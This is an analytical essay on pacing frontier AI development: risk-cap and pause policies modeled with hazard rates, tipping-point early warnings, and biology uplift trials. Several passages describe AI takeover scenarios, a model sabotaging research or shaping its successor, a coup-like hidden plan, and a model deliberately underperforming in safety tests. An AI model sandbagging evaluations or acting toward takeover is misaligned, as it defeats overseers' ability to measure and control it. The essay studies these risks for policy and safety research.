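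The invented numbers in the table illustrate the same point. In the 8-month case, the five-year risk was 28 percent. If developers made the same five years of capability gains in two and a half years, the risk would fall to 15 percent with protection also running twice as fast, but rise to 65 percent with protection on its old schedule. Safety experiments on the newest models might speed up along with the models, but laws, inspections and repairs to old infrastructure probably would not.

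For their policy results, Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that governments trade safety against consumption optimally, but they cite research arguing that actual policy is far from optimal. They add that their results are not a reason to oppose regulating the use of risky technologies, since much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from strict regulation arriving sooner.

Another argument for haste is that a superintelligent AI might protect humanity from other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) weighs this against the danger from AI and finds the other dangers too small to justify hurrying. It estimates that delaying superintelligence by a year would lower the risk from AI by about 1 percent and raise the risk from natural catastrophes by only 0.0001 percent. For nuclear war, it cites about a 1 in 1,000 chance of existential catastrophe per century.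 These figures favor delay by a wide margin, but only if a year of delay makes AI that much safer, which depends on what people accomplish in that year.

### Four ways to pace development

The AI Futures Project wants the US government to make sure that companies have such extra time and use it well. Its proposals for pacing consist of four options:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies could not improve their frontier models. The government might require them to use all their computing power, or compute, to serve customers with existing models.
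- **Minimum shares of compute.** For example, 70 percent would go to customers and 25 percent to safety research, with the code and results published. Publication discourages companies from passing off capability research as safety research, because competitors would get the benefits for free.
- **Older models for AI research.** Companies could use AI to help build new AI only if the helper had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. This would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to suit itself.
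- **A cap on risk.** Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the existential risk from each company, and the government would set a limit, such as 1 percent a month.

The group would start with the simplest measures and work toward the cap, choosing only one of the two options in between. It thinks a well-run cap is the best of the four, partly because companies could comply by using safer designs instead of slowing down. Fixed shares of compute would also gain most of their extra time at fairly low levels of capability, whereas the group thinks time is more useful near the end, when the danger is greater and more capable AI can help with safety research. However, a cap needs competent assessors who can resist pressure from the companies, and a hostile government could manipulate their judgments to punish a company it disliked.

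The 1 percent figure comes from a worked example of a "takeoff" that begins with an AI that can fully automate programming and ends with one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the example, a takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. With a risk cap, the United States could reduce that chance to around 40 percent while staying ahead of China, which the group estimates would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. A 40 percent chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51. Dividing that among three companies over 18 months gives each just under 1 percent per month. If the cap stretched the takeoff to 30 months, the same total would allow each company only about 0.6 percent per month.

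The group gives these numbers as an example and is highly uncertain about how fast takeoff will be and how hard it will be to make AI safe.

### One developer under a ceiling

Gan built an economic model to test whether a regulator could both cap the monthly hazard and limit how late any new capability arrives. The limit is 12 months, based on the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would need to catch up. A single lab represents the whole frontier, so the model leaves out competition between companies.

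The lab divides its growing supply of compute among customers, capability research and safety research. At any moment, the hazard rate is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\right]e^{-S}.$$

Here $F$ is capability and $\dot{F}$ is its growth rate. State hazard, $h(F)$, is a monthly rate. Step hazard, $k(F)$, is per unit of capability, so multiplying it by $\dot{F}$ gives a monthly rate too. $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge, such as methods for testing models and understanding what happens inside them. Adding about 0.69 to $S$ halves both hazards.

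Gan had no data on how much safety knowledge a month of research produces, so he inferred it from the AI Futures Project's two probabilities. A 75 percent risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and a 40 percent risk to 0.511. He treated the safer outcome as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, when models are still relatively safe and waiting adds only 0.018 to the hazard. The year of safety research must therefore cut the remaining hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, which requires each month of research to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

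In this scenario, three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last 3 of the 18 months. Compute doubles every 6 months and better models speed up research, so a lab at full speed covers the upper half of the capability range in those 3 months. The hazard rate climbs from about 0.005 a month to 1.2 a month. A rate can exceed 1 because it is not a probability; a month at 1.2 would mean a 70 percent chance of catastrophe.

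The ceiling is 4.9 percent a month for the three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so reducing it to the ceiling takes about 5.8 halvings ($2^{5.8} \approx 57$). With all compute devoted to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the lab needs at least 17 months of research. It has 30 months, of which 18 come from a full-speed takeoff and 12 from the permitted delay. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan's fitted value, no policy could meet the ceiling within the permitted delay.

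Gan assumes that a lab at full speed spends 5 percent of its compute on safety research. In this model, raising that share to 100 percent makes safety knowledge grow only 2.7 times as fast, because some learning needs no dedicated compute and extra compute has diminishing returns for the rest.

Gan then proposes a practical policy called "learn-then-replay". The lab spends a year using all its compute for safety research, then develops its models on the original schedule, a year late. Compute has quadrupled in the meantime, so capability research needs only 12.5 percent of it instead of 50 percent, and safety research gets the rest. The probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed.

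The difference is even larger than that, because the 8 percent figure assumes that safety research is only 69 percent as productive as the fitted value. That is the lowest productivity at which both promises hold under this policy. At the fitted value, the risk is 2 percent. But customers would get no service for 30 months, and even over five years they would lose 13 percent of the value they would otherwise have received. Under a gentler version with 7.5 months of learning, they would lose 4 percent, and the risk at the fitted value would be 8 percent.

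A lab can also reduce the danger without slowing down. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that reaches every capability on its original date and takes the extra compute for safety from its customers, most heavily at the start. If customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff, the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent. If the original risk is 25 percent instead of 75, it falls to 14 percent.

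The ceiling on monthly hazard does not by itself keep the total risk low. A lab that stayed at 4.9 percent a month for 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. Learn-then-replay has a much lower chance because its hazard stays well below the ceiling until near the end. Gan notes that a limit on cumulative hazard would control the probability directly.

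### How much depends on safety research

Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. The fitted value of 8.3 percent comes from the AI Futures Project's illustrative numbers and from Gan's decision to treat the project's safer outcome as a one-year pause. If the true value were below about 4.8 percent, no policy could fulfill both promises.

Gan therefore tried different assumptions about safety research and what follows the takeoff. For each one, he adjusted four rules so that they delayed development by the same 12 months, and kept the risk at full speed at 75 percent. The probability of catastrophe fell by the following number of percentage points, with a minus sign where it rose:

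| Assumption | Minimum shares of compute | Pause with safety research | Ceiling | Older models for AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 58.6 | 54.8 | 10.5 | 6.8 |
| Safety research a quarter as productive | 15.3 | 20.8 | −24.5 | −12.1 |
| Productivity triples during takeoff | 63.2 | 55.3 | 65.0 | 18.9 |
| Half of knowledge carries over | 47.2 | 41.9 | −1.9 | −0.1 |
| State hazard continues after takeoff | 64.3 | 55.5 | 52.3 | 29.8 |

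The ceiling does surprisingly badly in the main scenario, although the AI Futures Project considers it the best measure in principle. The lab slows down only when it reaches the ceiling, late in the takeoff, so most of the development is over before it does its extra safety research. Minimum shares of compute and an early pause build up knowledge from the beginning, which then protects all later development. But the ceiling comes out slightly ahead if safety research triples in productivity as models improve. The AI Futures Project's argument that time is more valuable late in the takeoff depends on a similar gain in productivity.

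This comparison somewhat understates how much the ceiling can reduce risk, because Gan tested one simple way of complying with it, and a lab that planned ahead could do better. Learn-then-replay also complies with the ceiling and reduces the risk far more.

If safety research is weak, slowing down late can be worse than doing nothing, because the lab spends extra months with its most dangerous models while learning little. When research achieves nothing, minimum shares of compute raise the risk by 5.4 points, and the rule on older models raises it by 16.8. But a one-year pause at the start, with all compute used to serve customers, lowers it by 4.7 points. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the lab later spends less time at each of the most dangerous levels.

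That benefit depends on the assumption that step hazard is proportional to speed. If $\zeta$ is above 1, the rush could add more risk than it removes. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that if countries leave a lot of compute unused under an international agreement, takeoff could be very fast once the agreement ends.

Gan keeps the full-speed risk at 75 percent in every row, which also affects the results. When safety research is weaker, he lowers the hazard that models would have without it, so that the total stays the same. If he instead keeps that hazard fixed and halves the productivity of safety research, the full-speed risk rises to 93.5 percent. The original ceiling then lowers the risk to 88.1 percent, with a delay of nearly 33 months.

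### Whether knowledge carries over to stronger models

Gan's main scenario assumes that what researchers learn from early models protects equally well against later ones. If a method for catching deception works on today's models but fails on a more capable one, the early research is worth less. If half of the knowledge loses its value during the takeoff, learn-then-replay can keep both promises only if the productivity of safety research is about 7 percent higher than the fitted value.

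Fading knowledge also gives little reason to delay a pause. In the main scenario, a 12-month pause devoted to safety research works best at the very start, when it reduces the risk from 75 to 15 percent. If research becomes three times as productive during the takeoff, an immediate pause is still best. If half the knowledge fades, the best start moves to month 2, but waiting has almost no benefit. Waiting until month 9 is worthwhile only if both happen, and even then it increases the risk reduction from 45 to just 48 percentage points.

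In this model, pausing early is a fairly safe choice because it is usually best, and it does only about 3 points worse than waiting in the one case where waiting clearly helps. Carryover may also be easier to measure than the hazard itself, since researchers can check whether a safety method that works on one generation of models still works on the next.

### Whether the danger ends

The 75 percent in the AI Futures Project's example covers only the takeoff. Gan's main scenario also counts no hazard after it, assuming, for example, that an AI still under control by then could help make its successors safe. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider what might happen if that assumption is wrong. They expect an AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people to take over society's key decisions, and they expect that people could not reverse this.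 If its goals conflicted with human survival, extinction might follow at once. It might also come later, when the AI learned something new or gained a new ability, or when a random event triggered an extinction risk that had been "quietly mounting in the background".

Such a risk could be hard to notice for a long time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.1 percentage points a year. The chance of extinction is then 5 percent within 10 years, 18 percent within 20 and 71 percent within 50. A generation could enjoy great prosperity and reasonably believe that the danger had passed. In Growiec and Prettner's account, people can no longer interfere with the AI after the takeover, so they must make it safe beforehand.

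Growiec and Prettner conclude that a government acting in everyone's interest would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of this kind. If it couldn't reduce the risk to zero, it might prefer not to build such an AI. The only exception they find is when the benefits of ever-greater wealth have no upper limit and so could outweigh the loss of humanity's future.

The last row of the table above models a milder form of continuing danger, in which state hazard persists after the takeoff but shrinks as safety knowledge grows. The ceiling then lowers the risk by 52.3 points instead of 10.5, because knowledge gained late can still reduce the danger in the years that follow. Since Gan keeps the total risk at full speed at 75 percent, the row can't show how much continuing danger would add to the total. If the hazard grew after the takeoff, as it does in Growiec and Prettner's case, even a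 policy that got humanity safely through the takeoff might only postpone the catastrophe.

### What the hazard rate leaves out

An AI takeover may be as hard to date as gradual disempowerment. The AI Futures Project notes that it would probably involve many steps, each giving the AI a little more power. It could be dated to the day a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's data center, or the day the US government can no longer shut down the AI companies. A definition based on a later event, such as a billion deaths, is easier to agree on, but by then governments may have lost the power to intervene. Two assessors using different definitions could agree about everything a company was doing and still disagree about whether it was meeting a risk limit of 1 percent a month.

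Gan's model also omits the slow damage to trust and institutions that Kasirzadeh describes, because its hazard depends only on capability, speed and safety knowledge. One could add this damage by letting $h(F)$ grow over time even when capability stays the same, which would make waiting more dangerous unless people also repaired the institutions. Because Gan assumes that $h$ and $k$ change continuously with capability, the hazard can climb steeply but cannot jump when a small advance pushes a system past a tipping point.

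## Why steady progress can produce sudden harm

Harm could arrive suddenly even while AI abilities improve steadily, for at least three reasons. Some tasks succeed only if a long series of steps all go right. Some outcomes depend on whether an attacker is better than a defender. And a society under growing strain may lose the stable state it used to return to after each shock. Only the third involves a tipping point, so the usual statistical signs that one is approaching would not reveal the other two dangers.

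### Chains of steps

Suppose an AI agent working on its own needs 50 steps to break into a company's network, and any mistake ruins the attempt. If it gets each step right with probability $p$, and mistakes on different steps are independent, it succeeds with probability $p^{50}$. The agent succeeds 8 percent of the time when $p$ is 0.95, 36 percent when $p$ is 0.98, and 61 percent when $p$ is 0.99.

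Raising an agent's accuracy on each step from 95 to 99 percent is a gain of only four percentage points, but it makes mistakes five times rarer. This matters a lot in long tasks, because halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps an agent can complete in a row with the same chance of success. Performance can also improve without a better model. If an agent with 95 percent accuracy per step catches and repairs half of its mistakes, it performs like one with 97.5 percent accuracy, and its success rate over 50 steps rises from 8 to 28 percent.

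Real steps are rarely equally hard. If an agent gets each of 49 steps right 99 percent of the time but can't do the 50th, it always fails, however much it improves on the other 49. Once it can do the last step half the time, it succeeds in 31 percent of attempts. A safeguard that reliably blocks one step can therefore provide a lot of protection, but if it fails, the risk may jump suddenly because the agent has already improved at the other steps.

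Attackers can also try again, so a persistent attacker becomes dangerous well before the success rate of a single attempt is high. If each attempt has an 8 percent chance of success, ten independent attempts give about a 57 percent chance of at least one success.

### Whether abilities emerge suddenly

In 2022 and 2023, researchers argued over whether language models acquire abilities abruptly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In their examples, such as arithmetic with a few digits, accuracy stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply, so extrapolating from smaller models' scores would not have predicted the jump.

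Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often came from the scoring. If a test gives credit only for a completely correct five-digit answer, a model's score rises from 3 to 59 percent when its accuracy per digit rises from 50 to 90 percent. With partial credit, the improvement looked smooth. They also found that more than 92 percent of the supposedly emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

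Partial-credit scores help forecasters because they start to rise before full-credit scores do. But all-or-nothing scoring is right for many important tasks. A stolen password with one wrong character doesn't work, so a hacker's success rate really can jump while the underlying accuracy improves smoothly.

Later work suggested that scoring doesn't explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their error in predicting text. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until that error fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

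Some of these jumps may still be predictable. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues trained smaller models directly on a task, which made the ability appear earlier. In some cases this let them predict when it would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. At the pace Gan assumed, with compute doubling every 6 months, a fourfold increase takes a year, so this is useful but fairly short notice.

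### Contests

In a contest, a small improvement can change who wins. Suppose a company takes 10 days to fix each newly published flaw in its software, and attackers need 11 days to work out how to exploit it. Every attack fails, but if AI saves the attackers two days, they all succeed. Real times vary, so the change would be less abrupt, but a modest gain could still reverse most of the results.

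Chess ratings give a more realistic curve. Under the Elo system, a player who trails an opponent by $d$ points can expect to score

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

of the available points. A program that trails a grandmaster by 250 points scores 19 percent. If it gains 50 points a year, roughly the pace that chess programs kept up for decades, it draws level after five years and scores 81 percent after ten. Nothing unusual happens to the program in the year it moves ahead.

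The change is sharper over a long series of encounters. A side with a 48 percent chance of winning each encounter has a 10 percent chance of winning the majority of 1,001 independent encounters. If its chance of winning each one rises to 52 percent, its chance of winning the majority rises to 90 percent. A long campaign of cyberattacks might resemble this if the overall result depended on many similar encounters.

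Better AI gives attackers no advantage if defenders improve equally fast. Estimating how close attackers are to overtaking defenders therefore requires measuring the defenders' abilities as well as testing what AI can do for attackers.

### Whether gradual progress gives enough warning

Many people find gradual progress reassuring because weaker systems should fail first and let researchers learn from the failures. The philosopher Will MacAskill used this argument against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The book argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Rob Bensinger, 2025) quotes the main passages of MacAskill's review.

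MacAskill argues that humans will have help from AI in making a superintelligence safe. They would start with AI slightly below human level, use its help to make the next system safe, and repeat this with each more capable system. During this period, people could use large amounts of AI labor for safety research and would see much more clearly what the first superintelligent systems will be like. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to treat a gradual approach as having "little or no value".

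In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) discusses the critic Clara Collier's argument that slow, continuous progress would give humanity several distinct attempts at the problem instead of one. She did not conclude that gradual progress makes AI safe. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she explained that she objected to the claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nothing anyone plans to do now could work at all.

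Bensinger replies that a smooth rise in cognitive ability need not produce a smooth rise in practical power. He imagines a ruler who feels safe from a coup because his general receives only one new soldier a day. The army grows gradually, but one day it is large enough to overthrow him. Tests done before the general could succeed are a poor guide to what he will do once he can. Even reading the general's mind might not solve the problem. If the ruler catches him wondering whether a coup would work yet and trains him to stop, that training must still hold when a coup would succeed.

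Steven Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the difficulty to landing on Mars. Engineers can only approximate the conditions a spacecraft will face before it enters the planet's atmosphere, and a wrong expectation can destroy it, as seems to have happened to the Mars Polar Lander. Max Harms writes in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the book's main scenario uses AI systems that can't improve themselves much because Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to show that their argument doesn't need an explosive leap in capability.

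In Bensinger's analogy, however, the ruler's defenses never improve. If the ruler also gained a loyal soldier every day, or could dismiss the general once he had 50, slow growth would help a great deal. MacAskill's case depends on defenses improving in this way. Bensinger doubts that AI will bring such improvement, because he expects that a system too weak to notice that its goals differ from people's will also be too weak to solve the problem.

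MacAskill told Bensinger that the option to slow AI down would be extremely valuable. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring three to five years of progress at the current rate. Five years of warning could then shrink to 12 to 20 months, even if progress were perfectly smooth. Mowshowitz thinks people are already ignoring clear warning signs. But he also sees hope in the period when AI is between ordinary and exceptional human ability, since people could accomplish a lot in years or even months if they used the time well.

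Much of this disagreement depends on whether weaker systems will make failed attempts that people can see. Criminals who use unreliable agents leave evidence of failed break-ins, and defenders can watch the success rate rise. An attacker, human or AI, who waits until success is likely leaves no such evidence. Gradual progress should therefore give better warning of careless misuse than of a planned takeover.

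### Losing a stable state

A system can also collapse under ordinary strain without anyone attacking it. In the simplest model of this, $x$ stands for the system's health and $r$ for the strain on it:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -r + x - x^3.$$

Health stops changing when $x - x^3 = r$. Without strain, the system has a healthy stable state at $x = 1$ and a collapsed one at $x = -1$. The dividing line between them is at $x = 0$. After a shock, the system recovers if $x$ is still above the line and collapses if $x$ is below it.

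As strain grows, the healthy state gets slightly worse and the dividing line rises to meet it. They meet at $x = 1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.577, where $x - x^3$ reaches its highest nearby value of $2\sqrt{3}/9$, or about 0.385. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, derive the same threshold in a review of tipping points in the climate and other Earth systems. Before the threshold, the model behaves as follows:

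| Strain $r$ | Healthy state | Sudden drop that causes collapse | Time for a small shock to fade by half | Variance, compared with no strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 1.5 |
| 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 1.31 | 3.8 |
| 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 3.65 | 10.5 |

At a strain of 0.38, the system still has 63 percent of its original health but can survive only about a tenth of the shock it could once absorb. When strain passes 0.385, the healthy state no longer exists, and $x$ falls to about −1.15 even without a shock.

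Reducing the strain slightly would have prevented the collapse, but it can't reverse it. At a strain of 0.3, the healthy state exists again, but the collapsed state does too, and the system stays in the collapsed state. That state disappears only when the strain, $r$, falls below −0.385. Removing all the strain is therefore not enough, and recovery requires negative strain, which amounts to active support.

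### Slower recovery as a warning

Small shocks to the healthy state fade at a rate of $3x^2 - 1$, which is 2 when the system is under no strain and falls to zero at the threshold. Scientists call this slower recovery critical slowing down, and it may let people detect an approaching collapse before health has dropped far.

When recovery is slow, the effects of one shock last until the next one arrives. The system then fluctuates more widely (higher variance), and each measurement resembles the previous one more closely (higher autocorrelation). In the model, the correlation between measurements one unit of time apart rises from 0.14 without strain to 0.83 at a strain of 0.38.

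Unfortunately, most of the increase in variance comes near the threshold. At a strain of 0.3, more than three quarters of the way there, variance has little more than doubled. It nearly triples between 0.35 and 0.38.

Experiments on living systems have found these signs. In *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point Leading to Population Collapse*, Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) studied yeast cells that depend on one another to break down sugar. A population that becomes too sparse can't feed itself and dies out. As the researchers diluted the populations more heavily, fluctuations became larger and slower before the collapse.

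Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) describe an experiment on a whole lake in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*. They gradually added predatory fish over three years until the food web reorganized, and monitored a nearby lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the change was complete.

Climate researchers have looked for the same signs in the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of currents that carries heat northward. Fang and colleagues describe an analysis of sea temperature and salinity from 1900 to 2020 that found rising variance and autocorrelation. They call it a robust warning that collapse could be imminent, which seems too strong. In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*, Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) found that reasonable choices about data and assumptions gave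 collapse dates between 2050 and 8065.

### False alarms and missing warnings

In *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, Masuda (2026) points out that steadily growing random noise can produce a strong upward trend in variance even when no tipping point is near. He therefore tests whether variance rises along a straight line or along the accelerating curve that theory predicts near a tipping point, and raises an alarm only when the curve fits much better three times in a row.

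In 100 simulations of a system similar to the one above, Masuda's method detected the threshold every time before the system reached it. Its estimates of the threshold were less reliable. The true threshold was about 3.08, but when the alarm came before strain reached 2.4, the estimate was far too low. People who want an early warning may have to accept a poor estimate of how much more strain the system can take.

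Studying past collapses can make warning signs look more reliable than they are. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, simulated systems that collapsed purely by chance. When they selected only the runs that ended in collapse, as historians of real disasters necessarily do, common warning statistics produced more false alarms.

Even an accurate measurement of how much a system has weakened may not predict whether it will collapse. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) simulated systems in which strain rose toward either 1 or 3, and the healthy state disappeared at 2. Strain weakened the system in both cases but made it collapse only in the second. Extending the recent trend often distinguished the two, but a trend that fits past data very well may not continue,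 and the method failed in other cases, such as when strain changed direction.

A large random shock can cause a collapse while strain is still well below the threshold, with no slowing beforehand to detect. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points: Early warning and wishful thinking*, concluded that such shocks caused the abrupt warmings of the last ice age that are recorded in Greenland's ice. If so, there would have been little possibility of early warning.

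A change can also be too fast for a system to follow, even if the same change would be harmless at a slower pace. Fang and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified climate model in which conditions move between the same two points at different speeds. At a speed setting of 0.16, the temperature adjusts and the climate stays in its original state. At 0.18, just above the critical speed of about 0.175, the climate collapses, although a stable state exists throughout. If AI put society in a similar position, slowing development slightly could prevent a collapse even if developers eventually reached the same capabilities. That would be a reason to slow down regardless of how much safety research people do with the extra time.

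Collapses can also spread from slow systems to fast ones. Ashwin and colleagues found cases where researchers could predict the collapse of a slow system but not the collapse it then caused in a faster one. Suppose public trust erodes for ten years and then collapses over a month, setting off a bank run. The banks might show signs of trouble only during that month, even if regulators had watched them carefully for the previous ten years.

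### Whether AI is pushing society toward a tipping point

There appears to be no established measurement of critical slowing down in AI's effects on society. At least one study has looked for it in human history. In *European Neolithic societies showed early warning signals of population collapse*, Downey, Haas and Shennan (2016) reported signs of it in population estimates for early farming communities. Those estimates covered thousands of years, whereas frontier AI models change every few months.

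For AI, the best variable to track would be one that small shocks disturb often and that people can measure the same way for years. Candidates include how long hospitals take to restore service after a cyberattack and how long accurate reporting takes to displace a fabricated news story. Recovery time would be a better choice than variance, because AI could raise variance by making attacks larger, even if institutions were no less stable.

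The data requirements are still demanding. Masuda's variance test needs 100 measurements at each of eight levels of strain before it can make its first comparison, and strain has to stay nearly constant during each set of measurements. If a country takes six months to recover from a serious shock and AI changes substantially in the meantime, nobody can measure how well the country recovers at one level of AI capability. Faster processes, such as software repairs or responses to online fraud, would be easier to study.

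Researchers could instead compare many institutions at the same moment. In *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points on complex networks*, Masuda (2026) found that this method works poorly when the parts of a system differ from one another, as hospitals or banks do. He simulated collapses on networks, including one with the structure of the US power grid. Five common indicators gave conflicting results, and the same indicator on the same network could rise before one kind of collapse and fall before another.

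A more basic problem is that Kasirzadeh assumes society has a tipping point, which nobody has established. In the yeast experiment, researchers started populations at different densities under the same conditions, and some survived while others died, which is direct evidence of two stable states. Nobody can run such an experiment on a society. Countries with similar levels of AI use might offer a rough comparison, though they differ in many other ways.

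Even if there is no social tipping point, the chain-of-steps and contest mechanisms could still cause sudden harm. Recovery times would still be worth tracking too. If a hospital network takes six weeks instead of two to recover from a cyberattack, another attack is three times as likely to arrive before it has recovered.

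## What controlled experiments show

Researchers can test single steps toward a catastrophe, though not the catastrophe itself. They can give some people an AI system and others only the internet, then compare how well the two groups do a task that a dangerous project would require. The difference is the system's uplift. Random assignment should roughly balance talent and motivation between the groups, so a large gap is probably due to the AI. Similar experiments can test whether AI agents lead one another astray and whether people notice when a machine makes a mistake.

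### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind in a biology laboratory, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

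In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, the trial's main measure, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet group. AI made no detectable difference, but with so few successes, the trial could have missed a large one. The 95 percent confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

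The researchers had expected far more successes. They planned the trial around success rates of 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12 and 27 percent. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measurements suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69 percent of the AI group and 55 percent of the internet group succeeded. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical one by 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had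 finished, so it deserves less weight than the main measure. Still, it makes it unlikely that those models multiplied those users' chance of success by more than about 2.6 on average.

The trial also left out some obstacles that a real attacker would face and some sources of help they would have. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't need to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. But they couldn't ask anyone for advice or study after hours.

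### Good answers and failed experiments

Novices do much better with AI when they only have to answer questions. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people without biology training eight sets of problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.6 to 6.9). Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four sets that experts had attempted.

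The groups were small (10 and 47 people), and the 10 alternated between working with and without AI rather than being randomly assigned to one or the other. But even the low end of the interval matches the high end of the laboratory estimate. Someone who read only the written results would expect far more success in the laboratory than the novices in Cambridge had.

Part of the explanation is that laboratory work requires physical skill and a trained eye, which people learn more easily by watching than by reading. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Novices also have trouble recognizing a wrong answer or knowing what to ask next, whereas standard tests usually contain precise questions written by experts.

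Even on written tests, people don't get everything they could from AI. Zhang and colleagues found that AI working alone often beat novices who were using it. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that on a set of difficult virology questions, experts averaged 22 percent, novices with AI 28 percent, and the latest models alone 55 to 61 percent. Some of the gap between the novices and the models exists because the novices had older models, but much of it may close as people get used to working with AI, so uplift could grow even if the models stayed the same.

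Trained people can already get further with AI, at least in written plans. In June 2026, Anthropic reported trials of its model Claude Mythos 5. In one, five teams planned a hypothetical biological attack. Each team had a biologist with a PhD, someone with operational experience and an expert AI user. The teams rated the model's help as moderate to high at most stages, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. In a separate exercise on protecting crops from disease, all six teams had AI, and two of the three teams of general biologists outperformed all three teams with specialists. Six teams are too few for a firm conclusion, and no team in either exercise had to make its plan work in a laboratory, but the result suggests that AI can sometimes replace specialist knowledge in planning.

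A control group can't correct for a model that deliberately underperforms. In many of its tests, Anthropic used a version of the model it had trained not to refuse harmful requests, but on a small fraction of tasks that version still considered refusing or deliberately doing badly. Anthropic doesn't think this changed its conclusions significantly. If a future model held back more often and hid it better, the tests would make it look safer than it was.

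### How quickly a null result dates

If a trial finds a large uplift, later models will probably provide at least as much unless developers add safeguards, but a trial that finds none provides evidence only about the models it tested. The newest model in the trial by Hong and colleagues was six months old when they published their results in February 2026. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, according to a co-author writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The co-author recommends running such trials about twice a year to check whether the cheaper written tests are still a good guide.

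*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' notebooks, gives a specific reason to think that newer models would help more. In one task, people had to choose materials from a list before they could start, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those. Others chose an unsuitable method. Only 29 people attempted something that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 percent) finished the task. The original count of 12 out of 56 had made it seem that most people failed for lack of practical skill.

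Mid-2025 models often gave bad advice at this stage, but according to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had started correctly and 41 percent had succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity experts rely too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience, since the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. A new trial with 2026 models could test this directly.

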